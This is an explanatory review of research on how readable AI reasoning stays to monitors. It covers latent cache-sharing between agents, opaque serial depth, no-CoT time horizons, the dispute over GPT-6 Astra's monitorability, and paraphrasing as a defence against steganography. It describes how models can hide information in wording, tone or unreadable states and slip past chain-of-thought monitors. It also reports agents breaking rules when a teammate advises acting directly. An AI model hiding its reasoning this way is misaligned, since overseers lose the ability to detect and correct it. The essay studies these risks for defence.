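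The shared numbers can hold far more information than text. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, represents each step as 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits each, these can hold 16,384 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits. A model won't use all of this capacity, but under an assumption about how models represent ideas, Zou and colleagues calculate that conveying one step of the larger Qwen3-14B in text could take about 471 tokens.

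When agents pass each other a cache instead of text, an inspector can't read what was sent. Schemas, hint detectors and character limits don't work either, because a cache contains no text for them to check. In LatentMAS, the cache also includes the model's internal representation of everything the first agent read. If the first agent had read a malicious email, the next agent would receive the representation of that email, which would defeat the purpose of a quarantined model.

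LatentMAS has a debugging mode that converts an agent's internal steps into text. This could help developers find mistakes, but the next agent still uses the cache, not the text, so an inspector would have to trust that the conversion left out nothing important.

Errors can spread through shared caches as well. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the first model misunderstood a question and led the receiver to a wrong answer. A written analysis can also mislead the receiver, but a person could read it and find the error. Fu and colleagues also suggest that sharing caches could improve privacy because the models exchange no explicit text, but the absence of text also makes the exchange harder to supervise.

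### When withholding a message is unsafe

A designer might respond to these risks by letting fewer messages through. In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (November 2026), Junru Zhu tested what happens when an agent doesn't receive a message from its teammates. The tests used invented office tasks, such as approving a payment or granting access to an account, each with a rule about what must happen first.

The last agent in the team, the executor, chooses once whether to check the requirement and then act, act directly, or do nothing. Software runs the same choice in two versions of the task, one where the requirement is met and one where it isn't. Acting directly in the second version breaks the rule.

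The other agents write their message only once. The executor then faces the same decision with the real message, with neutral text in the same format, or with no message. Any consistent difference between these conditions must come from what the executor received, because the rest of the team's work is identical.

In 48 of the tasks, the executor already had a safe way to act. In the other 12, it needed to know where to look up the requirement, and only the message contained that information. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 4 Maverick, attempted each task five times. The results below for the 48 tasks come from teams of four agents.

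| Tasks | Outcome | Real message | Neutral text | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route already available | Broke the rule | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Safe route already available | Completed the task when allowed | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |
| Message needed for the safe route | Completed the task safely | 88.7% | 22.1% | 14.6% |
| Message needed for the safe route | Broke the rule | 0% | not reported | 10.0% |

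When the executor already had a safe route, withholding the message prevented nearly all violations but also stopped many legitimate tasks. In 12 tasks where the executor needed the message, withholding it reduced safe completion by 74.2 percentage points and caused violations that did not occur with the message. Junru Zhu designed these 12 tasks to depend on the missing information, so the figures don't show how often real agents face this problem.

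In a follow-up on the 48 tasks, whether the executor broke the rule depended heavily on what the message recommended. When the message told it to act directly, the executor broke the rule in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 when it received neutral text. When the message recommended checking first, it broke the rule in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 with neutral text. Withholding good advice therefore caused some violations even where the executor could have found the safe route by itself.

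The models differed mainly in the advice their own teams wrote. Teams using Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting directly in the 240 cases examined. Their messages caused no additional violations and raised safe completion by 41.3 percentage points compared with neutral text. Blocking these messages would have lost that gain without any measured reduction in violations.

Junru Zhu also tried two instructions that let the message through but told the executor to be careful with it. Telling the executor to treat recommendations as evidence, not authority, reduced violations by 9.4 percentage points but also reduced completion of permitted tasks by 17.7 points. Telling it to check the requirements before acting reduced each by 8.9 points.

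A more selective design could pass on facts but not recommendations. For a payment, the handoff might have a field for the location of the approval record but none for advice to go ahead. The executor would then check the record itself. Junru Zhu suggests separating information from authority in this way but has not tested a complete system that does so.

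## Written text as the only link between a model's reasoning steps

A single language model has to send itself text when it works on a long problem, whereas agents exchange text because a designer connected them that way. Nearly all language models are transformers, a kind of network with a fixed number of layers. Each layer does a little computation on lists of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. A forward pass, which is one trip through all the layers, ends with the choice of one token. The software adds the token to the text, and the next pass starts from the first layer.

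Suppose a 60-layer model has to follow 200 clues, each naming the locker that holds the next clue, and needs one layer per clue. It can follow 60 clues in one pass. To continue, it must write down the name of the locker it has reached, so that the next pass can start from there. The whole chain takes four passes, so the model has to write at least three locker names, and anyone who reads them can see how far it has got.

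The key-value cache keeps internal numbers from earlier passes, but this information only moves up through the layers. For example, layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for every earlier token, but not what layer 41 computed. Only the chosen token goes from the last layer back to the first.

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next layer, can in principle hold 131,072 bits if it has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each. That is nearly 7,900 times as much as the token.

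A 10,000-token chain of thought could carry 166,000 bits, so the narrowness of each token does little to limit how much information a model can pass to its later steps over a whole task. The safety benefit comes from the text being readable and from long reasoning having to go through it.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based a safety proposal for reasoning models on this link. Developers train these models to write out long working before they answer or act. The training rewards good final answers but doesn't directly grade the working, so the working can contain things that training would have removed from the answers, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can look for them.

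### Opaque serial depth

How well this argument applies to a particular model depends on how much the model can compute between tokens. Counting layers gives a rough idea, but some layers do more computation than others, and engineers don't always agree on what counts as a layer. In March 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, proposed a more exact measure based on circuit depth, a concept from the theory of computation.

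A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so gates that can work side by side count only once. Adding 1,000 numbers takes a depth of 10, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on.

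The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude circuits enormously larger than the network, because otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit, however much reasoning the network did.

To get from depth to opaque depth, an analyst marks the points where a person can read the intermediate result, such as each written token. Then

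opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(f_u)

where f_u is the function that computes u from the readable points before it. In other words, it is the longest stretch of step-by-step computation with nothing readable in the middle.

The researchers work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron's last step is to apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

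| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is generally too hard, so the researchers calculate an upper bound by counting the operations in one circuit that they know computes the right function. For Gemma 3, Google's family of models with downloadable weights, the bounds at maximum text length are 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. That bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling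 the length of the text adds 20.

These calculations took hours by hand. The researchers also released a program that takes seconds and gives bounds about 28% higher. It needs only the network's design, so developers can run it before training a model. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a sample model that has 91 billion parameters and uses about 11 billion of them for each token. It gave 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, so a larger model can have a much smaller depth.

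Changing how information moves between tokens has a larger effect. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the number of values in the hidden state, T the number of tokens and C the number of reasoning steps that produce no text. The last column ignores the logarithms and assumes 60 layers and 10,000 tokens or steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) | 60 |
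| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D | 10,060 |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds the hidden state back to the first layer | L × C × (log T + log D) | 600,000 |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between tasks | No limit in terms of L, T and D | No limit |

An unreadable memory has no such limit because a model can read an item, work on it, store the result, and repeat this in the next task. A bound would have to account for how many times the model uses the memory.

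Depth matters because some problems need many steps in sequence. If widely believed conjectures are true, no shallow circuit can solve certain problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time. One such problem is a standard form of planning where actions have partly random outcomes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

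### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points the analyst marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no precise definition of "readable". They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. An analyst can also consider how training shaped the text. If a model learned to write by imitating people, its words probably mean roughly what they mean to people. Further training that rewards only correct answers weakens this argument.

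Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned the second suggestion into a rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They count an output as readable if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images. Nearly all the tokens must have got their meaning from that training, which excludes newly invented tokens and raw hidden states. Developers also must not have altered the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data.

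The rule against altering the model closes a loophole. Without it, a developer could train one network to encode a hidden state as a long passage of text, and another to decode the passage back into the same state. The model would then appear to reason in words, although the text would only be an encoding of the hidden state.

Ordinary training doesn't disqualify the text, even if it makes the text impossible to follow, so a model whose written reasoning has turned into gibberish keeps the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that developers can calculate before training, when nobody can know how legible the text will be. They recommend tracking depth alongside direct tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect what a model is doing.

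They call the measure NLS depth, where NL stands for natural language and S for separated. In an earlier version of the work, published in September, Redwood Research gave an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In a model with 60 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers (2¹³) and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

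| How the 60-layer model runs | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in text, for any number of tokens | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Runs all its layers twice before choosing each token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| Takes 1,000 latent steps without writing | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

Writing 1,000 tokens doesn't increase the depth, because each token ends one unreadable stretch and begins another. Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000, so the model with 1,000 latent steps is about 300 times as deep as the deepest of these. A model that reasons in text would need 60,000 layers to match it.

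The figures are not comparable with the Gemma bounds, because Redwood Research lets a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. The same network therefore has a smaller depth under Redwood's rules than under those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

Recurrence doesn't always add much depth either. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally carries a hidden state from token to token. But the same result can be computed in parallel, so Mamba's NLS depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, uses a similar technique. Redwood Research considers Kimi K3's extra depth somewhat concerning, but it attributes the high figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, to a flaw in the definition. DeepSeek V4 Pro performs a few operations that take little compute in a very long sequence, which adds a lot of depth but little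 computing power.

### Tasks that need no written working

A model needs to write out intermediate steps only when a task takes more sequential steps than one pass allows. With 50 clues instead of 200, the 60-layer model could find the last locker in a single pass and write only the answer. Many decisions that worry safety researchers may also take few steps. Once a model has the relevant facts, it might need only a few steps to choose to mislead a user, though working out a long plan would take many.

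Depth is also a poor measure of how much useful reasoning a model can do in one pass. The larger Gemma model's 11,662 steps are mostly additions and multiplications, and the figure is only an upper bound. Training can also increase how much reasoning a model does at the same depth. Redwood Research points to work that trains models to do several steps of a chain of thought in one pass, which shortens the text. Even when a model has to write, its words may not mean what they seem to, and researchers test for this by paraphrasing the text.

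Researchers directly measure how well models reason without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, does this when it tests new models before release. Monitors typically review an agent's actions and reasoning text, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, so they may miss any reasoning that a model can do without text.

AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. The researchers expressed difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need.

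According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take people an estimated 40 minutes. The highest estimate for any earlier model in the tests was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words.

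A separate group of researchers got a similar figure for Astra using a wider range of tasks. They had introduced their method in Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The paper tested 14 models without chain of thought (CoT) on questions from 43 benchmarks and compared each model's success rate with the time people need. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that it completes half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the best horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

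*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes the group's test of Astra on 37 of the benchmarks. The researchers told Astra to give its final answer as the first token. Astra complied and used no reasoning tokens in the background. But it scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection had too few long tasks to show where it would begin to fail. The time horizon estimate therefore depends on how the researchers made up for the missing tasks. The figures below come from the 31 benchmarks with short answers.

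| Approach | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the real benchmarks only | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assume Astra fails all of them | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied | 9 minutes |

Other choices for the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks gave middle estimates between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. The researchers settled on a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, and thought 15 to 40 minutes most likely. They noted that this agreed with an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes, which was based on maths alone.

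At the old rate of doubling, going from 3 minutes to 20 would have taken almost three years. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Other figures from the same test are less dramatic. Astra's horizon for succeeding 80% of the time was about a minute and a half, even with the imaginary benchmarks included. The median horizon across the sixteen benchmarks that individually gave usable ones was two to three minutes, close to GPT-5.5's overall figure. That median leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra did best, so it probably understates the improvement.

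The scores themselves are firmer evidence, because they don't depend on imaginary tasks. Neither model wrote any working.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

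Astra was given a different instruction from the earlier models, which helped it answer without reasoning first, but the different wording is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 50 points. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, but its weak results on sudoku and KenKen suggest that some tasks still require written reasoning.

The researchers also tried putting the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition maths question, and Astra's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. The numbers were the same for every question, so they could not carry a result from the last layer back to the first. They probably helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. Opaque serial depth hardly reflects this help, because it counts only steps in sequence.

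### What developers gain from latent reasoning

Developers have good reasons to want models that write less, because writing takes time and choosing a token discards the alternatives. Latent reasoning, which passes vectors between steps instead of text, can keep those alternatives. COCONUT, a method from researchers at Meta, feeds the entire hidden state back into the first layer. Other methods feed back a blend of several likely tokens instead of choosing one.

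In 2025, LatentMAS agents were several times as fast as agents that wrote to one another, but only slightly more accurate. The LatentMAS agents also shared their internal states, so latent reasoning may account for only part of the gain. By the NLS measure, three such agents working in sequence, with up to 80 steps each, could take 240 latent steps before any text appeared.

Recurrent depth is a more modest change. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before choosing each token. If the 60-layer model runs all its layers twice, it has the depth of a 120-layer model but stores half as many weights. This saves memory but not computation, since every loop still has to run. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the commercial appeal as getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper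 model. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers that people can't reliably read.

Astra's scores show how much better a 2026 model can be at unwritten reasoning. Its 38-point lead over GPT-5.5 in competition maths is far larger than the accuracy gain from LatentMAS. But the two OpenAI models may differ in size, training data and training methods as well as architecture, so the scores can't show how much any one difference contributed to the lead.

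### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who co-developed NLS depth and wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Some critics object to any step, however small, that makes a model's reasoning less readable. They want a firm norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance, and they fear that competition would make a first exception hard to reverse.

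Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day in a post that the Chinese technology site IT之家 translated in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). He wrote that the depth of OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. He promised to explain those reasons later. Kahn (2026) also reported, in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that Pachocki said OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

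As Hashim points out, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the post.

A factor of two rules out the most worrying designs, because a model that took 1,000 latent steps would be about 1,000 times as deep as one that wrote text after every pass. But it still allows a model that runs its layers twice. Redwood Research argues that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of growth in depth at the usual pace. Outsiders also can't convert Pachocki's ratio into an absolute depth, because they don't know how deep GPT-4 is.

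OpenAI confirmed on 3 September that Astra was harder to monitor. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. Monitorability fell at most output lengths, according to passages quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

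The company found no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It took this as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That fits the argument from depth, because a model can do those tasks without writing.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, which asked developers to report how well monitors can follow their models' reasoning. OpenAI did report the drop in monitorability. The critics object to the design decision that may have contributed to it.

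A week later, Redwood Research said the cause of the drop was unclear, but that the public evidence was consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. A deeper model would be expected to make large gains on tasks with many dependent steps, such as chains of lookups, as Astra did. But better training could produce the same gains by fitting more reasoning into each pass, so they don't establish that the architecture changed.

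*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published on 10 November 2026 with Pachocki among its authors, gives a fuller account of the causes. It studies how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one, and describes both as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without text, as did lower perplexity (better text prediction before later training). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase control over the chain of thought.

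These findings partly support what each side said in September. Architecture can reduce a model's need to write, as the critics feared, but Pachocki was right that monitorability can also fall for other reasons. One of these is better prediction, which is a basic aim of training a language model, so a company that never used recurrence would still face the problem. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

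These findings don't settle how much recurrence contributed in Astra's case, if OpenAI used it. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the NLS depth of their models, which would give outsiders a number they could compare across companies instead of "within a factor of two". To separate the effects of looping and better training, OpenAI would also need to compare models that differ only in how many times they run their layers.

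## Rewriting a model's reasoning with a weaker model

A model can record an intermediate result in details of its written reasoning that look arbitrary to a reader, such as a choice between two synonyms, and use the result later. A monitor that reads the written reasoning can miss this hidden reasoning.

In one proposed defence, a strong model writes some reasoning, a weaker model (the paraphraser) rewrites it in other words, and the strong model continues from the rewrite. The rewrite should preserve the stated argument but lose anything that depended on the exact wording. Agents can use the same defence for the text they send each other.

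Developers use a weaker model to paraphrase the reasoning because they have to trust the paraphraser not to pass on hidden content. A paraphraser as capable as the model that wrote the reasoning might recognise a hidden message and preserve it. A weaker model can often still paraphrase the reasoning, since rewording an argument is usually easier than thinking of it.

The rewrite also has to replace the original completely, including its entries in the strong model's key-value cache. Otherwise, later steps could still use those entries, regardless of what the paraphraser changed.

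### An early test of whether wording matters

The first evidence came from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether models were hiding anything in their reasoning. The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model reworded the beginning of each chain of thought, and the original model then finished the reasoning and answered. The researchers reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer, which any accurate rewrite would keep. They also hid the question from the rewording model so that it would be less likely to improve the argument.

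Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all the tasks. If the exact wording had carried useful information, accuracy should have fallen.

The test could detect little on most of the tasks, though, because writing out reasoning did little to improve accuracy on them. It raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on algebra problems but by less than 5 points on six others, and it lowered accuracy on the last task. The chains of thought were also only about four sentences long, whereas later reasoning models can write thousands of words.

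### Measuring how much survives a rewrite

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, took the result as a sign that models of the time were probably not hiding reasoning on such tasks. That made it hard to test a defence on a model's natural behaviour, so they first showed that a model could learn to hide a step when trained to. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's, which it had to infer from an indirect clue. The model matched the user 54% of the time when it answered directly and 80% when it could store the intermediate result in an innocent-looking sentence. Even with 2,000 worked examples, it failed to learn to use the hidden step accurately in two of six training runs.

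To test paraphrasing, they then built the strongest hiding schemes they could and measured what got through:

1. A scheme hides a random string of bits in a model's answer to an ordinary question.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the scheme tries to recover the bits from the rewrite.
4. GPT-4 judges the quality of the answer before and after rewriting, by comparing it with a reference answer.

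GPT-4 wrote the answers in most of the tests, so the paraphraser was the weaker model. Two of the six schemes needed direct access to the writing model's word probabilities, which OpenAI's models did not provide, so Llama 2 7B wrote the answers for those two.

The questions were 256 varied instructions from AlpacaEval, many of them open-ended, and 254 algebra problems from AQUA-RAT. On the algebra problems, the judge looked only at the quality of the working, because the final answer is a single letter that any paraphraser can copy.

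Ordinary answers leave plenty of room for hidden messages. Llama 2's algebra answers averaged 807 characters and had an entropy of 521 bits, much of it from wording choices that make no difference to the reader.

### Counting the bits

The decoder usually recovers some messages and not others, so the researchers needed a way to turn its success rate into bits. Suppose each hidden message has n bits, and the decoder recovers the whole message in a fraction f of cases. If every other attempt produces a random wrong message, the information that gets through is

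C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The two subtracted terms give the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what the sender wrote. With 16 possible messages, n is 4. If the decoder is right half the time,

C = 4 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂(15/0.5) = 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits

At a 50% success rate, the receiver therefore gets much less than half of the 4 bits, because it can't distinguish the correctly recovered messages from the wrong ones.

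| Share of 4-bit messages recovered | Information that gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 in 16 (no better than guessing) | 0 bits |
| 50% | 1.05 bits |
| 90% | 3.14 bits |
| 100% | 4 bits |

The formula ignores partly recovered messages, so it can underestimate how much information gets through. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other ways of counting and reached the same conclusions.

The paper calls C the capacity, but C measures only what six particular schemes achieved. A better scheme might achieve more, so C is not an upper limit, unlike the capacity of a yes/no handoff.

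Because C is an average, it can also be low despite occasional large leaks. Some of the schemes used 30-bit messages, and the formula gives such a scheme an average of 2 bits per answer if about 8% of its messages arrive intact.

### At most 3 bits per kilobyte

Some schemes could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality, but paraphrasing the answer nearly always reduced this to less than 2 bits. For a 750-character answer, 2 bits is just under 3 bits per kilobyte, the paper's main figure. Only the schemes that lowered answer quality the most got more than 1 bit through the paraphrasing.

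The figure depends on two conditions. First, the paraphraser must see the question. One version had instructions to keep all the information in the text, which can include irrelevant details planted to carry a message. The other saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it.

The second condition is that something penalises strange answers. Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked, which exposed the most blatant scheme. They then modified that scheme to give an honest answer instead whenever its output looked suspicious. The modified version avoided the penalty and still got an average of 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser, with only a small loss of quality.

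Some messages survive paraphrasing by chance. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each spot an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the paraphraser misses it and the decoder finds it, so the average leak is roughly n × q × (1 − q) bits. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the average leak for a 30-bit message is about 2.7 bits.

### Quality, price and delay

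Paraphrasing lowered the rated quality of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's open-ended answers by 8%. On the algebra problems, the loss was very small compared with the difference in quality between the two models.

A paraphraser that receives the question could answer it itself instead of using the strong model's text. That would remove the hidden message but also the benefit of using a strong model. To check for this, the researchers compared the paraphrased algebra answers with several substitutes. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo received GPT-4's final answer as a hint and wrote its own working. The paraphrases scored better than all the substitutes and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 Turbo.

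At OpenAI's prices in October 2023, having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite GPT-4's output added about 5% to the cost. The delay was a bigger problem. Rewriting every answer made users wait about 50% longer, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4. Prices and speeds have since changed, but the delay still depends on how much faster the paraphraser is than the original model.

### How often to rewrite

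If 3 hidden bits per kilobyte survive paraphrasing, a model that writes 100 kilobytes of reasoning before a paraphraser rewrites it could pass 300 hidden bits to the next stage of the work. Until the rewrite, the model can also use everything it has hidden in the original wording. If the paraphraser instead rewrites each kilobyte before the model continues, only about 3 hidden bits pass from each step to the next.

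In the example of the model that follows clues from locker to locker, suppose there are 1,000 lockers and the model is hiding which one it has reached. Identifying a locker takes about 10 bits, so the model would need four kilobytes of rewritten text to pass on that information secretly, compared with a few characters if it wrote openly. A long hidden calculation would be impractically slow at that rate.

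Frequent rewriting doesn't reduce the total, however. If the model can reread all 100 rewritten kilobytes, they may still contain 300 hidden bits. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next could therefore slowly accumulate information that its monitors can't see. A developer can limit the total by restricting how much earlier text the model can read at once.

Nor does a low rate stop agents that already share a plan and need only one bit as a signal to act.

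### What a rewrite has to keep

A paraphraser removes information hidden in a model's wording, but it has to preserve the meaning, so it leaves information hidden in the model's choice of what to say. If a model illustrates a point with one of 64 equally suitable examples, the choice carries 6 bits, which an accurate paraphrase preserves because it keeps the example.

Roger and Greenblatt describe this as a limit on what a weak model can write. The paraphraser may notice that an example looks oddly specific but be unable to write an equally good replacement. The same problem arises if the strong model chooses a large prime number for an encryption program. The number could contain a message, but a weak paraphraser may be unable to find another that works.

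In other cases, the paraphraser doesn't understand the text well enough to change it safely. For example, two function calls in a program may work in either order, so the writer can encode one bit in the order it chooses. The paraphraser can remove that bit by swapping the calls, but the program breaks if their order matters. Checking whether it does can require a detailed understanding of the whole program. Researchers have nevertheless proposed having a weaker model rewrite a stronger model's code and actions, which they call trusted editing.

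Developers can instead give the model fewer free choices. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising it for using an obscure example where a standard one exists, requiring it to take prime numbers from a well-known library, and enforcing strict coding rules. Like a schema, these measures limit what the model can say before its text reaches the paraphraser.

A paraphrase may also keep information carried by tone. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. The decisions in the training data depended on nationality, but the researchers penalised the model for mentioning it. The model learned to describe applicants more positively or negatively instead. Its decisions were about 90% accurate, while the openly stated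 rule, whether income exceeded expenses, could have given at most 70%.

Anwar and colleagues don't count this as steganography, because a model without that training could predict the decisions from the summaries equally well. But a paraphraser that preserved the tone of a summary would also preserve the bias, even though no sentence in the summary gave the real reason for the decision.

### Hiding a message is easier than hiding a calculation

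The 3-bit figure may overstate the risk from a single model's reasoning. In the test, each scheme only had to conceal an existing message. A model that hides its reasoning has to work out something new while writing text that appears to be about something else.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) compares three abilities: hiding a known message in ordinary text, reasoning in an obviously unreadable code, and hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The last was the hardest for models to learn, and the researchers knew of no earlier work that demonstrated it in their sense. The trained GPT-3.5 Turbo came close, but it hid only one intermediate result, using a method its trainers had supplied.

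This difference affects where paraphrasing is most useful. An agent passing a secret to another agent needs only the first ability, so the 2023 measurements apply directly to handoffs. For a single model's chain of thought, they are a cautious estimate.

Some of the tested schemes used programs that today's models might not be able to imitate, and the encoder and decoder both knew the scheme in advance. But Roger and Greenblatt also warn that more capable models, after long training, could find schemes that people would not think of. The gap in ability between the two models may also grow. If only a very weak model can be trusted to paraphrase, it may damage a much stronger model's reasoning.

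### What rewriting does to newer reasoning models

Lanham and colleagues found that rewriting leaves accuracy almost unchanged, but this holds only partly for models trained to reason at length. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine such models from 2025, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine had solved.

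The researchers stopped each model 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through its reasoning and changed what it had written. In one condition, another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, paraphrased everything so far. In others, the researchers added a wrong step, a false fact or an unrelated passage. The original model then continued from the altered text eight times, and the researchers counted how often at least five of the eight answers were right.

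The models nearly always recovered, even from false statements. On the maths problems, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although scores generally stayed high. On the science and logic problems, irrelevant insertions did more harm and paraphrasing lowered accuracy less. The comparison puts paraphrasing at a slight disadvantage because paraphrasing changed all the text up to that point, while the other changes affected only the latest step.

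The loss seems to come from the paraphraser's more confident style. Reasoning models often express doubt as they work, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Such doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in unaltered reasoning, but in only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the models wrote next. The models therefore checked their work less often. Seven of the nine models also wrote 22% to 62% less on average after a paraphrase, while the other two wrote over three times as much. One of those two wrote far more after every kind of change, so paraphrasing probably wasn't the cause.

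Von Recum and colleagues recovered some of the loss by adding the word "Wait" after the paraphrase. The share of logic problems with at least five correct answers rose by 3 percentage points when the paraphrase came early and by 0.2 points when it came near the end. A paraphraser told to preserve expressions of doubt might avoid more of the loss, but they did not test one.

Such a loss also makes it harder to test for hidden reasoning by paraphrasing, including when the test retrains a model on the paraphrases. Accuracy can fall because the original text contained hidden reasoning, or only because the paraphrase is worded too confidently.

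### Training a paraphraser to reveal hidden content

Roger and Greenblatt used an ordinary model with a short prompt and left the training of specialised paraphrasers to others. Anwar and colleagues trained one to reveal hidden content instead of destroying it.

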